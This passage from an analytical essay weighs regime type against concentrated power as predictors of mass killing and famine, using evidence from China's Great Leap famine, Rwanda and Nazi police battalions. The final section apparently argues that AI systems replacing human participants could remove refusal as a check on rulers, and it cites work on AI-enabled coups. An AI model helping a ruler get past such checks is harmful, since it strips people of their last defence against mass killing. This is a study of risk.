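Defenders of democracy can reply that these cases show what happens when people have no vote, so the remedy is to give them the vote. They can also point out that autocracies have killed far more foreigners. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan murdered mostly foreigners. A democracy's free press and parliamentary opposition can also sometimes help people who have no vote.

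The Boer War of 1899 to 1902 offers some support for this reply. British forces in South Africa burnt farms and held families in camps to defeat Boer guerrillas, a strategy that Downes examines in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*. About 28,000 Boer civilians died in the camps, most of them children. In 1901, the campaigner Emily Hobhouse published an account of the conditions, and opposition politicians criticized the government in Parliament. The government sent a commission of women to inspect the camps, and death rates fell sharply over the following months.

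At least 14,000 black Africans also died in separate camps. Hobhouse had not visited those camps, the commission did not inspect them, and British politicians gave them much less attention. Publicity can protect people who cannot vote, but only if voters hear about them and care what happens to them.

### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen argues that democracy also prevents deaths from deprivation. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he claims that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Newspapers report the first signs of hunger, so the government can't plead ignorance, and ministers who fail to act may lose the next election. Famines rarely affect more than a tenth of a country's population, so the victims are too few to win an election by themselves. But relief for a group that size is usually affordable, and public debate can persuade other voters to demand it.

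His main example is India. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed between 2 and 3 million people, and independent India has had no famine on that scale. In China's famine of 1958 to 1962, which killed roughly ten times as many people, no opposition party or free newspaper could challenge the government's policy or expose the false harvest reports.

Critics of Sen's theory have offered several counterexamples. Hunger killed people in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, and demographers have estimated that tens of thousands died during a drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s. The political scientist Olivier Rubin adds Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both of which had elected governments. Sen's defenders can answer that the death tolls were fairly small, or that these countries were not fully functioning democracies. But if they treat every famine as proof that a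 democracy was not fully functioning, no evidence could count against the theory.

Sudan in 1988 is the hardest case for Sen. Perhaps 250,000 southerners died while an elected government in Khartoum armed militias that stole their cattle and destroyed their crops. Fighting had prevented many southern constituencies from voting in the 1986 election.

A more recent famine also struck people who had no vote in the country that controlled their supplies. In August 2025, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, the system that United Nations agencies and aid organisations use to measure hunger, confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City. Israel, which controlled what entered Gaza, rejected the finding.

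Democracy seems to be less effective against ordinary malnutrition than against famine, which gets more news coverage. Sen himself stressed this in a 1989 book with the economist Jean Drèze. They calculated that almost 4 million fewer people would have died in India each year if its death rate had been as low as China's. Over eight years, those extra deaths would outnumber the deaths they estimated for China's famine.

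### War and wealth

Liberal democracies rarely fight civil wars on their own territory, and most of them are rich, so it is hard to tell whether elections, peace or wealth protects their citizens. Butcher and colleagues find that a successful coup roughly quadruples the odds of targeted mass killing by a government. Electoral democracy reduces the odds by a similar factor, compared with closed autocracy. A country would have to be about ten times as rich to get the same reduction from wealth alone.

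Even these comparisons depend on the dataset. Wealth has a significant effect on genocide and politicide in Butcher and colleagues' list but not in the Task Force's. Internal conflict and coups raise the odds of genocide and politicide on both lists, so upheaval is a more reliable predictor than wealth or regime type.

Adjusting for war and wealth doesn't fully solve the problem. If democracy prevents civil wars by giving people a peaceful way to change their government, then comparing only countries with the same amount of war understates its benefit. But if wealth makes a country both democratic and peaceful, then ignoring wealth overstates that benefit. Researchers need to know which causes which to choose the right adjustment, and this is hard to establish because governments don't introduce or abolish elections at random.

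Forecasters can avoid this question because they only need to know which countries are in danger. The Early Warning Project starts with about 30 variables and selects the most useful ones statistically. A high rate of infant deaths may predict mass killing because it reflects poverty, weak government and past war. The rate is therefore useful for forecasting, but it can't show whether elections save lives.

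Poor democracies that have fought long internal wars are the best test, because neither wealth nor peace can explain their record. Harff gives India and Colombia as examples of countries with severe upheaval and little trade, and neither appears on her list of genocides and politicides. Sri Lanka, which also had an elected government, is on the list for the killings of 1989 and 1990. Colombia's record is worse than its absence from the list suggests. A Colombian war crimes court found in 2021 that soldiers had murdered at least 6,402 people between 2002 and 2008 and falsely presented them as guerrillas killed in combat. Elections and courts didn't prevent those murders, but journalists and victims' families were able to expose them, and the court has since charged generals.

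## Does dominance predict mass killing?

The dominance explanation predicts that killing differs among dictatorships, as well as between dictatorships and democracies. Dictatorships in which colleagues can overrule the leader should kill less than those in which one person decides everything. People should also be in more danger when they can't fight back or leave. The evidence is stronger for the prediction about leaders than for the one about victims.

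### Personalist rule and repression

Researchers used to sort dictatorships into types, so a regime counted as personalist or not for as long as it lasted. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses a dataset that scores how personalist each dictatorship was in each year between 1946 and 2010. The dataset's coders look for eight signs of one-man control. They ask, for example, whether the leader personally decides who gets high office, whether he controls the security services, and whether the ruling party's top committee merely approves his choices. With yearly scores, researchers can follow a single dictatorship as its leader gains or loses power.

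Frantz and colleagues conclude that repression increases and respect for human rights falls as a leader personalises power. One likely reason is that members of a party committee or a council of generals have their own supporters and can sometimes refuse an order. If the leader replaces them with relatives and bodyguards, nobody near him can safely object.

Davenport and Armstrong found that small steps away from dictatorship make no measurable difference to repression. Dictatorships can still differ in how repressive they are, and part of the difference seems to depend on how much power the leader shares. But repression includes torture and political imprisonment, so a dictator can become much more repressive without committing mass killing.

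### Mao's rise above his colleagues

China is a useful case because its leader's power changed while its type of regime stayed almost the same. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without competitive elections. The Polity project scores the country at −8 for 1960 and −7 for the years after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, a difference within its margin of error.

Mao was always the most powerful person in the party, but in 1956 he still had to argue with his colleagues. The premier, Zhou Enlai, and the economic planner Chen Yun resisted his plans for very fast industrialisation. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how this changed in 1958. At a series of party conferences, Mao attacked Zhou and Chen for "rightist conservatism" until they confessed their mistakes. The party removed cautious provincial leaders, such as Pan Fusheng in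 Henan, and Mao promoted enthusiastic supporters.

He then launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The government merged farms into huge communes and moved peasants into steelmaking and construction. About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. The grain harvest fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and by at least as much again in 1960. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, blame the fall on a systemic failure of central planning. The planners expected large gains from collective farming and diverted resources to industry before those gains appeared. They also took so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work well, which made the next harvest worse.

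### The Great Leap famine

Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The table combines yearly estimates by Fan and colleagues with their account of what the government did.

| Year | Excess deaths, in millions | Government policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | About 1 | Started the Great Leap Forward |
| 1959 | 4.1 | Took more grain than in 1958 and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes |
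| 1960 | 10.1 | Took slightly less grain but still exported about 2.7 million tonnes |
| 1961 | About 2 | Took much less grain and imported 5.8 million tonnes |

These figures add up to about 17 million, close to the lowest published estimate. Most of the deaths occurred before the government organised any national relief, although it had 16.5 million tonnes of grain in storage in 1960.

The government had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. Each autumn, it collected a quota from every region to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. By 1958 peasants no longer had private fields or grain stores, and they ate in communal kitchens. Officials also stopped them from leaving, so people whose kitchen ran out of food had almost nowhere to go.

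The 1959 harvest left rural China with enough food overall to keep its people alive, according to Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*. They calculate that after the government took its share, rural areas had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the average needed to stay alive at 804 calories, counting small children and old people. Millions of people could therefore have starved in the famine only if some places had far less food than others.

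The places with the least food often had the best farmland. Planners set quotas in advance by predicting each harvest from past ones, and they took a larger share from productive regions. To see why this was dangerous, suppose planners want to leave each peasant 200 kilograms of grain a year and take the rest, but the harvest is 20 per cent smaller than they expected.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Fertile province | Poor province |
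|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Left after the government takes its quota | 120 | 150 |

The fertile province grows more grain but ends up with less to eat, because the same percentage fall in the harvest means a larger loss of grain there, while the quota stays the same. If the planners had cut the quotas to match the harvest, people in both provinces would have kept 200 kilograms.

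Meng and colleagues found this pattern in data from 19 provinces. Death rates were higher where farms produced more food per person during the famine, but not in other years. Officials had falsified many harvest figures, so the three economists also estimated harvests from weather and soil conditions. For individual counties, they used the 1990 census to count survivors born around the time of the famine, since a severe famine leaves fewer of them. The pattern held in both checks. They estimate that the quota system accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths.

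Fan and colleagues object that the quotas were not rigid in normal times. After floods in 1954, the government cut the quota for Hubei province from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent it grain from elsewhere. Across the provinces, quotas generally followed the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They argue that the system stopped adjusting in those two years because the central leaders did not know how bad the harvests were. The two accounts are compatible. False reports would have kept quotas high, and a system that relied on past harvests would have made the error deadlier in fertile provinces.

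### Why officials did not report failure

In June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat harvest of 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places soon announced higher figures, and by September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, more than sixty times what Chinese farmers typically harvest today. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures exaggerated their grain output that year, from 13 per cent in Jilin to 308 per cent in Shandong. Mao and his colleagues began to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus. At his suggestion, farmers planted grain on about 10 per cent less land in 1959.

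Central leaders had few ways to check the reports. The party controlled the newspapers, and the government had closed the private markets where rising prices would have revealed a shortage. Local statisticians worked for the officials who were exaggerating. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial offices to publish whatever pleased their leaders and keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

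In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the campaign and the false harvest figures, and Mao had him dismissed. This gave county officials good reason to keep quiet, since even a famous general could lose his post for such criticism. In the Xinyang district of Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders concealed the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of this only in October 1960. He then sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to find out what was happening, presumably because he no longer trusted official reports.

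Ambition also made the famine worse. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces by their leaders' rank in the Central Committee, the party's main assembly of senior officials. Some leaders were full members, while others were alternates, who ranked lower, had far fewer privileges and could hope for promotion to full membership. Full members had little prospect of rising further because the Politburo above them had only about twenty seats, most of them held by veterans of the revolution (Farley, 2011, *Displays of Loyalty…*). Alternates therefore had more to gain from impressing Mao with large deliveries of grain.

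Provinces under alternates did deliver more, with a rate of excessive procurement about 3 per cent higher. Their death rate was also higher, by about 1.1 per 1,000 people, which would be roughly 33,000 extra deaths in a province of 30 million. Kung and Chen estimate that political rank alone explains about 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

Alternates may have differed from full members in other ways, such as age or experience. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, later reduced this problem by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, who should have been similar in most respects. The gap in grain procurement was even larger among them, as one would expect if the alternates closest to promotion tried hardest. *A Tragedy of the Nomenklatura?* (2014) considers both career incentives and loyalty to Mao as possible motives. The two are hard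 to tell apart because Mao promoted people who seemed loyal.

### Did Mao know?

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what different officials knew about the famine from how they distributed grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial leaders could sell some of the grain they had collected back to hungry villages. By 1959 or earlier, provincial leaders were selling back more where the famine was worse, so they probably knew about it. Beijing did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

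This is good evidence that the central government acted as if it didn't know, but an indifferent government might have acted the same way. Schmalzer (2019) begins *China's Great Leap Famine* with Mao's remark from 1959 that sharing resources evenly would only ruin the Great Leap. That year, Mao also said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Frank Dikötter takes this second remark as evidence that Mao accepted mass starvation, while other historians think it was a metaphor for cancelling half of the planned industrial projects. Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao would have sacrificed the peasants, because the peasants were the party's main supporters and the famine later damaged his standing.

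Whether Mao knew about the deaths matters less for the dominance explanation than for judging his guilt. If he knew, his colleagues could not make him stop, and if he did not, it was largely because he had punished people who brought him bad news. Concentrated control can therefore cause deaths the ruler doesn't intend, because it removes the people who would correct his mistakes.

### China after the famine

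Mao's position weakened after 1961. At a conference of 7,000 officials in early 1962, he faced unprecedented criticism, and the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, took over much of policymaking. The government's share of the harvest fell from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965 and stayed below 20 per cent for the next two decades. China had several more poor harvests but no more famines. It did not become a democracy, so regime type can't explain why the famines stopped.

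The later history fits the dominance explanation only in part. In 1966, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to get rid of Liu. The sociologist Andrew Walder estimates that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died in it, most of them killed by soldiers and officials. So political killing increased when Mao regained control, as the explanation predicts. But the grain quotas stayed low and there was no second famine, probably because the party had learnt from the first.

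After Mao died in 1976, his successors shared power and ended the mass campaigns. The army killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of protesters in Beijing in 1989, but nothing since 1976 has approached the death tolls under Mao. Shared power may explain the decline, but so may growing wealth. The killings of the early 1950s are harder to explain by Mao's dominance, because the party executed about 700,000 supposed counter-revolutionaries while his colleagues could still resist him on economic policy. The party had just won a civil war and feared its remaining enemies.

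China's current leader, Xi Jinping, has concentrated power again, and in 2018 he abolished the limit on presidential terms. His government has detained perhaps a million people or more in the Xinjiang region, most of them Muslims, but there is no evidence of killing on Mao's scale. This counts against the stronger form of the dominance explanation, in which dominant rulers eventually find a motive to kill.

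### Large armies and unchecked leaders

A government needs armed people both to carry out a massacre and to keep the peace, which may explain why researchers have found no consistent link between a state's military strength and genocide. *To Kill or To Protect* (Colaresi and Carey 2008) suggests that the effect of larger security forces depends on whether anyone can block the leader. It tests this on countries already in a severe crisis, such as a civil war or the collapse of a regime. The table shows what the argument implies for the risk of genocide.

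| | Small security forces | Large security forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions can block the leader** | Some risk, because the state struggles to keep order | Lower risk, because the forces mainly protect the public |
| **Nobody can block the leader** | Some risk, because the leader may want to kill but has fewer people to do it | Highest risk, because the leader can use the forces to destroy opponents and stay in power |

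A statistical model can test this with an interaction term, which lets the effect of one factor depend on another. If S is the size of the security forces and C is the level of executive constraint, a simple version is:

log odds of genocide = a + bS + cC + dSC

One extra unit of S then changes the log odds by b + dC. Suppose C runs from 1 to 7, as on Polity's scale, and b and d have the invented values 0.8 and −0.2. With the weakest constraints, the change is +0.6, so each one-unit increase in the security forces multiplies the odds of genocide by about 1.8. At the middle of the scale, the effect is zero. With the strongest constraints, the change is −0.6, which reduces the odds by 45 per cent. A researcher who ignored constraints and studied equal numbers of countries at each end of the scale would conclude that the size of the security forces made no difference.

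Colaresi and Carey report robust support for their idea that the effect depends on constraints. This is the most direct statistical support for the dominance explanation, because it combines concentrated control with the means of coercion. But army size is only a rough measure of coercive superiority. An army of 100,000 has an overwhelming advantage over unarmed villagers but not over a rebel force of the same size. Genocides are also rare, so a handful of cases could strongly influence the result.

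### Kalyvas and the violence of contested places

If coercive superiority leads to killing, civilians should be in the most danger where one side is completely in control. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues almost the opposite about civil wars. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), he separates selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets whole villages or groups. His model of selective violence has six steps:

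1. Each side wants to kill civilians who help its enemy, but it needs other civilians to identify them.
2. People inform on their neighbours only if the side they are helping can protect them from revenge.
3. Where the government has full control, informing is safe, but hardly anyone dares to help the rebels. The government therefore has little reason to kill.
4. Where the government is stronger but rebels still visit at night, some villagers help the rebels and others feel safe enough to inform on them. This is where the government kills most selectively.
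5. Where the two sides are equally strong, both have many enemies to find, but informers fear revenge from either side. Selective killing is rare, even though these places see the most fighting.
6. Where the rebels are stronger but not fully in control, the pattern reverses and they do most of the selective killing.

A side that has little control over a place has almost no informers there, so it may resort to indiscriminate violence, such as shelling a village or burning its houses. Kalyvas thinks this usually backfires, because innocent people are no safer than guilty ones and may join the other side for protection.

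He tested the model on villages in the Argolid region of southern Greece, where occupying German troops and their Greek allies fought a communist-led resistance movement in 1943 and 1944. He used interviews and records to establish who controlled each village and who killed whom. Most of the killings followed the pattern he expected. There was little selective violence in villages where the two sides were evenly matched.

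The model is strong evidence against the idea that more control always means more killing. However, Kalyvas designed it for armed groups that want to govern people, and he excluded attempts to exterminate them. Full control seems to make people safer only when the ruler wants their obedience. A government that wants a group dead doesn't need informers to prove what each member has done. The Nazi death camps operated in territory under firm German control, and in 1937 and 1938 the Soviet police shot almost 700,000 people with no rebel army nearby.

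### Weak states and militias

Several recent genocides have also occurred where governments were weak. Ahram (2014), in *The Role of State Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, observes that early accounts of genocide focused on strong totalitarian states, but in recent decades the killing has taken place in territories the state can't govern effectively. Such governments often work with militias. From 2003, for instance, Sudan's government armed the Janjaweed militias in Darfur and supported them with aircraft. Ahram suggests that outsiders who want to prevent genocide might need to strengthen some local armed groups instead of trying to build a strong state.

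Defenders of the dominance explanation can answer that a government may be weak overall but overwhelmingly strong against particular victims. Villagers in Darfur had no defence against aircraft. In Rwanda in 1994, the government was losing a war against Tutsi rebels, but most of the Tutsi its soldiers and militias killed were unarmed civilians who couldn't get past the roadblocks. To avoid circular reasoning, though, researchers would have to measure the victims' weakness before the killing begins.

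In *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered*, Uzonyi (2021) questions whether a collapsing state can commit genocide, because a government whose institutions have broken down may be unable to plan it and carry it out. He therefore expects state failure to make genocide less likely, although it gives threatened leaders a reason to kill. His argument implies that the most dangerous government is one whose leaders feel threatened but whose institutions still work, like Rwanda's in early 1994.

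### When killing pays

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, use economic theory to explain why a ruling group might want to destroy another group. Their model predicts that mass killing is most likely in countries with large income from natural resources, deep divisions between groups, low labour productivity, and institutions that limit how unequally the ruling group can divide the resource income.

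In a simplified example with invented numbers, a country earns $10 billion a year from oil and shares it equally among 10 million people, 2 million of whom belong to a minority. The ruling group would gain the minority's $2 billion by killing them all, but it would lose what it earns from their work through taxes and trade. If those earnings are $500 per person, the ruling group loses $1 billion and is still $1 billion richer, before the cost of the violence. If they are $1,500 per person, it loses $3 billion and ends up poorer. The main condition for killing to be profitable is that the victims' share of the resource income is larger than the value of their work to the ruling group plus the cost of the violence.

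The rule about sharing matters because a ruling group that expects to have to share the oil money may want fewer people to share it with, but a group that can keep it all has nothing to gain from killing the minority. The model therefore conflicts with a simple version of the dominance explanation, since a completely secure ruler can take what he wants without a massacre.

Esteban and colleagues tested the model with data on whole countries and on individual ethnic groups. They report that both sets of results confirm the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds. The analysis of ethnic groups can help to show which people within a country are in danger. But oil also helps dictators to stay in power and gives rebels something to fight over, so part of its effect may come through regime type and war.

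Rwanda had little mineral wealth, but its rulers were also about to lose some of their power. A peace agreement in August 1993 required them to share the cabinet and the army with the rebels, and the genocide began the following April. The ruling group still had soldiers, militias and a working administration, but it expected to lose control of them. The danger may therefore be greatest when a group is dominant but expects its dominance to end. That would also explain why insecure rulers often kill more than secure ones, even though killing on this scale requires a large advantage over the victims.

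### Threat, ideology and the order of events

Leaders who face a coup or a revolt have reasons both to concentrate power and to kill opponents. If they do both, concentrated power may appear in a statistical study to have caused the killing, when the threat caused both. In *Taking it personal?*, Grundholm (2020) treats personalisation as a strategy dictators use to survive, and notes that researchers have linked it to a lower risk of coups. The problem is particularly serious in studies of countries in crisis. As Uzonyi points out, many scholars think state failure both weakens the checks on leaders and increases the threat they face.

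A leader's death from natural causes helps with this problem, because nobody chooses when it happens. When Stalin died of a stroke in March 1953, the Soviet Union remained a dictatorship in an equally dangerous rivalry with the United States. Within a month, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and dropped a case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom the police had tortured into confessing to invented crimes. His successors had served him for years and shared his ideology, so the change is good evidence that concentrated control mattered. But this is only one case, and the worst of the killing had ended long before he died.

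Ideology could also explain both dominance and killing. Members of a movement that promises to remake society may give their leader unlimited power because they think the goal justifies it, and may kill people who seem to stand in the way. The Khmer Rouge are a plausible example. In China, Kung and Chen found that officials in the same party behaved differently depending on their chances of promotion, which suggests that ideology is not the whole explanation. Their finding can't show how much of Mao's own policy came from his beliefs.

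Killing can also produce dominance. By 1956, Soviet leaders acknowledged that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934. Most of the 98 died in 1937 and 1938. Their deaths made Stalin's control more complete, so a study that measured his control only at the end of the 1930s would mistake an effect of the killing for its cause.

### Dominance compared with regime type

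Studies of regime type often use democracy scores that include executive constraint. On Polity's 20-point scale, constraint on the leader can move a country's score by 7 points, more than any other component. The weakest constraint adds 3 points towards autocracy, and the strongest adds 4 towards democracy. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy also includes checks by courts and legislatures.

*Rulers as Mass Murderers* is one of the few attempts to separate the effect of constraints on leaders from that of elections. It uses Harff's list of mass killings and one of Rummel's, and a measure of veto points that depends on how many branches of government can block a decision. Leaders who faced more constraint were less likely to target civilians. Neither the level of political participation nor the openness of recruitment to the executive was associated with mass killing. This result favours dominance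 over regime type as an explanation, since it suggests that people are protected by someone's ability to stop the leader rather than by elections.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because strong legislatures and courts are rare in countries without competitive elections, and there are therefore few cases in which to observe constraint without them. The measure of veto points also counts formal branches of government but not party committees, so it would miss much of the difference between China under Mao and China under his successors. Defenders of the regime-type explanation can also argue that elections create most of these constraints and keep them in place, since a parliament that voters can't replace may soon stop objecting to what the government does.

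Dominance explains modestly more than regime type does. It can account for differences among dictatorships that regime type largely misses, such as the increase in repression under personalist leaders and the changes after Stalin's death. It also helps explain why elected governments have killed people who could neither vote nor resist. But most of the evidence supports concentrated control. Coercive superiority seems to make mass killing possible more than it motivates it, and the evidence better fits the weaker form of the explanation, in which the motive comes from elsewhere.

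A yearly score of how far parties, armies, courts and legislatures can block the ruler, covering both democracies and dictatorships, could settle more of the disagreement. The score would have to leave out elections, so that researchers could compare dictatorships and democracies whose leaders are equally constrained. If both killed equally rarely, dominance would be the better explanation. If the dictatorships still killed more, elections would have an effect of their own. Researchers could also study elected governments that face few checks, to see whether elections limit killing when other constraints are weak.

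Researchers would also need to record, before any killing began, which groups had weapons, outside protectors or a safe way to leave. Otherwise they can't tell whether governments attack groups because those groups are defenceless, or attack them for other reasons and the groups are usually defenceless too.

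## How many people mass killing needs, and what AI could change

A ruler whom nobody can overrule still needs help to kill thousands of people. Some people have to find, guard, move and shoot the victims, and others have to supply and pay the killers. Any of them could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the ruler would no longer have to worry about refusals. How much difference this would make depends on how often refusals have saved lives.

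### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) used postwar interrogations of 210 former German policemen to reconstruct how their unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, began killing Jews in Poland. The battalion had about 500 men, none of them selected or trained for murder. Most were middle-aged and came from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany, where they had worked as dockers, lorry drivers and clerks. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

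On 13 July 1942, in the village of Józefów, Major Wilhelm Trapp told his men that they had to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people. Fighting back tears, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. The man's captain began to berate him, but Trapp silenced the captain, and another ten or twelve men stepped forward.

More men dropped out once the shooting started. Some asked their sergeants for other duties, some lingered by the trucks and tried to look busy, and others missed on purpose until an officer excused them. Most kept shooting until dusk. *Ordinary Men* (Browning 2024), first published in 1992, estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, never became killers.

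These men faced fairly mild consequences for refusing. The day before the massacre, one lieutenant declined to take part, and Trapp protected him. The lieutenant went home to Hamburg that November and was later promoted. Other men who refused got extra guard duty or stayed at the same rank. Browning notes that in 45 years of trials, no defendant or lawyer documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment that defendants claimed was inevitable. Some policemen may still have feared it, but at Józefów their commander had offered to excuse them.

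The few men who explained why they had kept shooting cited cowardice or not wanting to look like cowards. Two who refused said they had a trade or business to return to, so a police career didn't matter to them. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argued instead that the policemen killed because, like most Germans of the time, they thought exterminating Jews was right. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?* compares his explanation with Browning's. Browning left the role of antisemitism open, because the interrogators hardly asked about it. If Goldhagen is right, the same men might have refused to shoot people they didn't already hate, whereas conformity could lead men to kill almost anyone.

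Dividing up the work made it easier to take part. After Józefów, the battalion mostly surrounded ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, while auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the close-range violence. Years later, the policemen described these operations with almost no sense of responsibility, often saying they had only been in the cordon.

A small force could therefore kill a great many people. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *Ordinary Men*, the battalion shot some 38,000 Jews in 16 months and sent 45,000 more to Treblinka. The wider campaign also required little manpower. Browning calculates that at least three-quarters of all Holocaust victims were still alive in March 1942 and at least three-quarters were dead eleven months later. The regime diverted almost no front-line troops to clear the Polish ghettos.

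### How many people took part in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 involved many more people. Some Rwandan officials have claimed that there were three million perpetrators, which is more than the whole adult Hutu population in the previous census. Other estimates were in the tens of thousands. The political scientist Scott Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, interviewed 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed, most of them chosen at random, and built up an estimate in four steps:

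1. He asked how many people had taken part in each prisoner's attack and how many *cellules*, Rwanda's smallest administrative units, they came from. The average was 22 attackers from each cellule.
2. He judged that the genocide had reached about 5,852 cellules, which gives 128,744 perpetrators.
3. Because different people joined on different days, he raised the average to between 30 and 35. He also added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, for a total of 185,560 to 214,820.
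4. He reduced the figure for areas where few Tutsi lived or which the rebels captured early, and settled on 175,000 to 210,000.

The third step raises the total by about half, and Straus knew of no systematic way to calculate it. But *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, a later study that used convictions, came to a similar figure. It estimates that courts found between 229,069 and 234,155 people guilty of violence, and over 600,000 more guilty only of property crimes.

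Straus's range equals 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men, and a small part of this group probably did most of the killing. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 civilians killed at that rate, they caused about 126,000 of at least 500,000 deaths. The remaining 20,000 perpetrators, who were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians, would have killed about 374,000 people. Prisoners have reasons to understate what they did, but even if the true average was twice as high, this minority would still have killed about half of the victims.

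| Group | People taking part | Deaths | Deaths per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Police Battalion 101, shootings only | About 500 | 38,000 | 76 |
| Rwanda, armed or especially zealous killers | 20,000 | 374,000 | 19 |
| Rwanda, other perpetrators | 180,000 | 126,000 | 0.7 |

The table leaves out people who helped without joining an attack, such as informers, clerks and railway workers. Ordinary participants also contributed to killings they did not carry out themselves. The economist Thorsten Rogall argues that so many people could die in about 100 days only because civilians joined in large numbers. His view is compatible with Straus's if many civilians found and surrounded victims whom others then killed.

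The prisoners Straus interviewed resembled a cross-section of Rwanda's adults, including farmers, teachers and carpenters, according to his university, UW–Madison. The sociologist Martin Shaw reports that most took part mainly because they feared other Hutu (*Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide, in World Politics, 2007*, 2009). Local organisers were more strongly motivated by the rebel threat and the president's assassination. Straus warns that what prisoners said about their motives is among the least reliable parts of his interviews, because fear is a convenient excuse. But the danger was real, since the killers also murdered some Hutu who refused to join them.

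More than four-fifths of Hutu men did not take part in any attack, but the genocide still killed most of Rwanda's Tutsi. A ruler who wants to destroy an unarmed minority doesn't need most people to help, as long as they don't interfere.

### When refusal has worked

If a fifth of a unit refuses to kill, the others can kill the same number of people in 25 per cent more time. Refusal therefore saves many lives only when the people who refuse are hard to replace or others follow their example.

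In 1943, Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in occupied Denmark, warned Danish politicians that the Germans were about to round up the country's Jews. The Danish police did not help with the arrests. Neighbours and hospitals hid people, and fishermen took about 7,200 Jews across a narrow strait to neutral Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500. In the Netherlands, where Dutch police and officials helped with the deportations, about three-quarters of the Jews died.

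Besides differing in cooperation, the Netherlands had almost twenty times as many Jews as Denmark and no neutral country nearby. German officials in Denmark also wanted to keep the country calm and did not search very hard. The Danish rescue is good evidence that refusal can save a threatened group, but its success depended partly on neutral Sweden being nearby and on the limited German search.

Civilians have also defeated coups by refusing to work. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and the coup collapsed within days. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who gave up power after much of society turned against them.

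In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and make it easier for soldiers to change sides, because unarmed crowds don't threaten soldiers' lives and may include their relatives. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

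Later research has weakened these conclusions. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that many campaigns classed as nonviolent had included riots. In 2020, Alexei Anisin argued that the data omitted many campaigns, and that nonviolence had no clear advantage once he added them. Chenoweth reported the same year that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to about a third since 2010. The effect of defection on success is also hard to measure, because soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that already seems to be losing.

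Davidson's account of coups, which he takes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, helps explain why soldiers' loyalty can change suddenly. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers all dislike an order to fire on a crowd, and that each will refuse if he expects at least half of the others to refuse. They will all shoot if they expect each other to obey, but none will if a few visible refusals convince them that at least half will refuse. For the same reason, a tenth of an army can carry out a coup if it convinces the rest that the coup has already succeeded.

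A single refusal may achieve nothing. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The authorities sent him to prison, and his troops went in without him.

Refusal has usually given the least protection to the people in the greatest danger. It has worked best when leaders ordered people to act against fellow citizens they sympathised with, and worst when the victims were an isolated minority or when rulers brought in outsiders to do the killing, as the rubber companies did in the Congo.

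### The argument about AI-enabled coups

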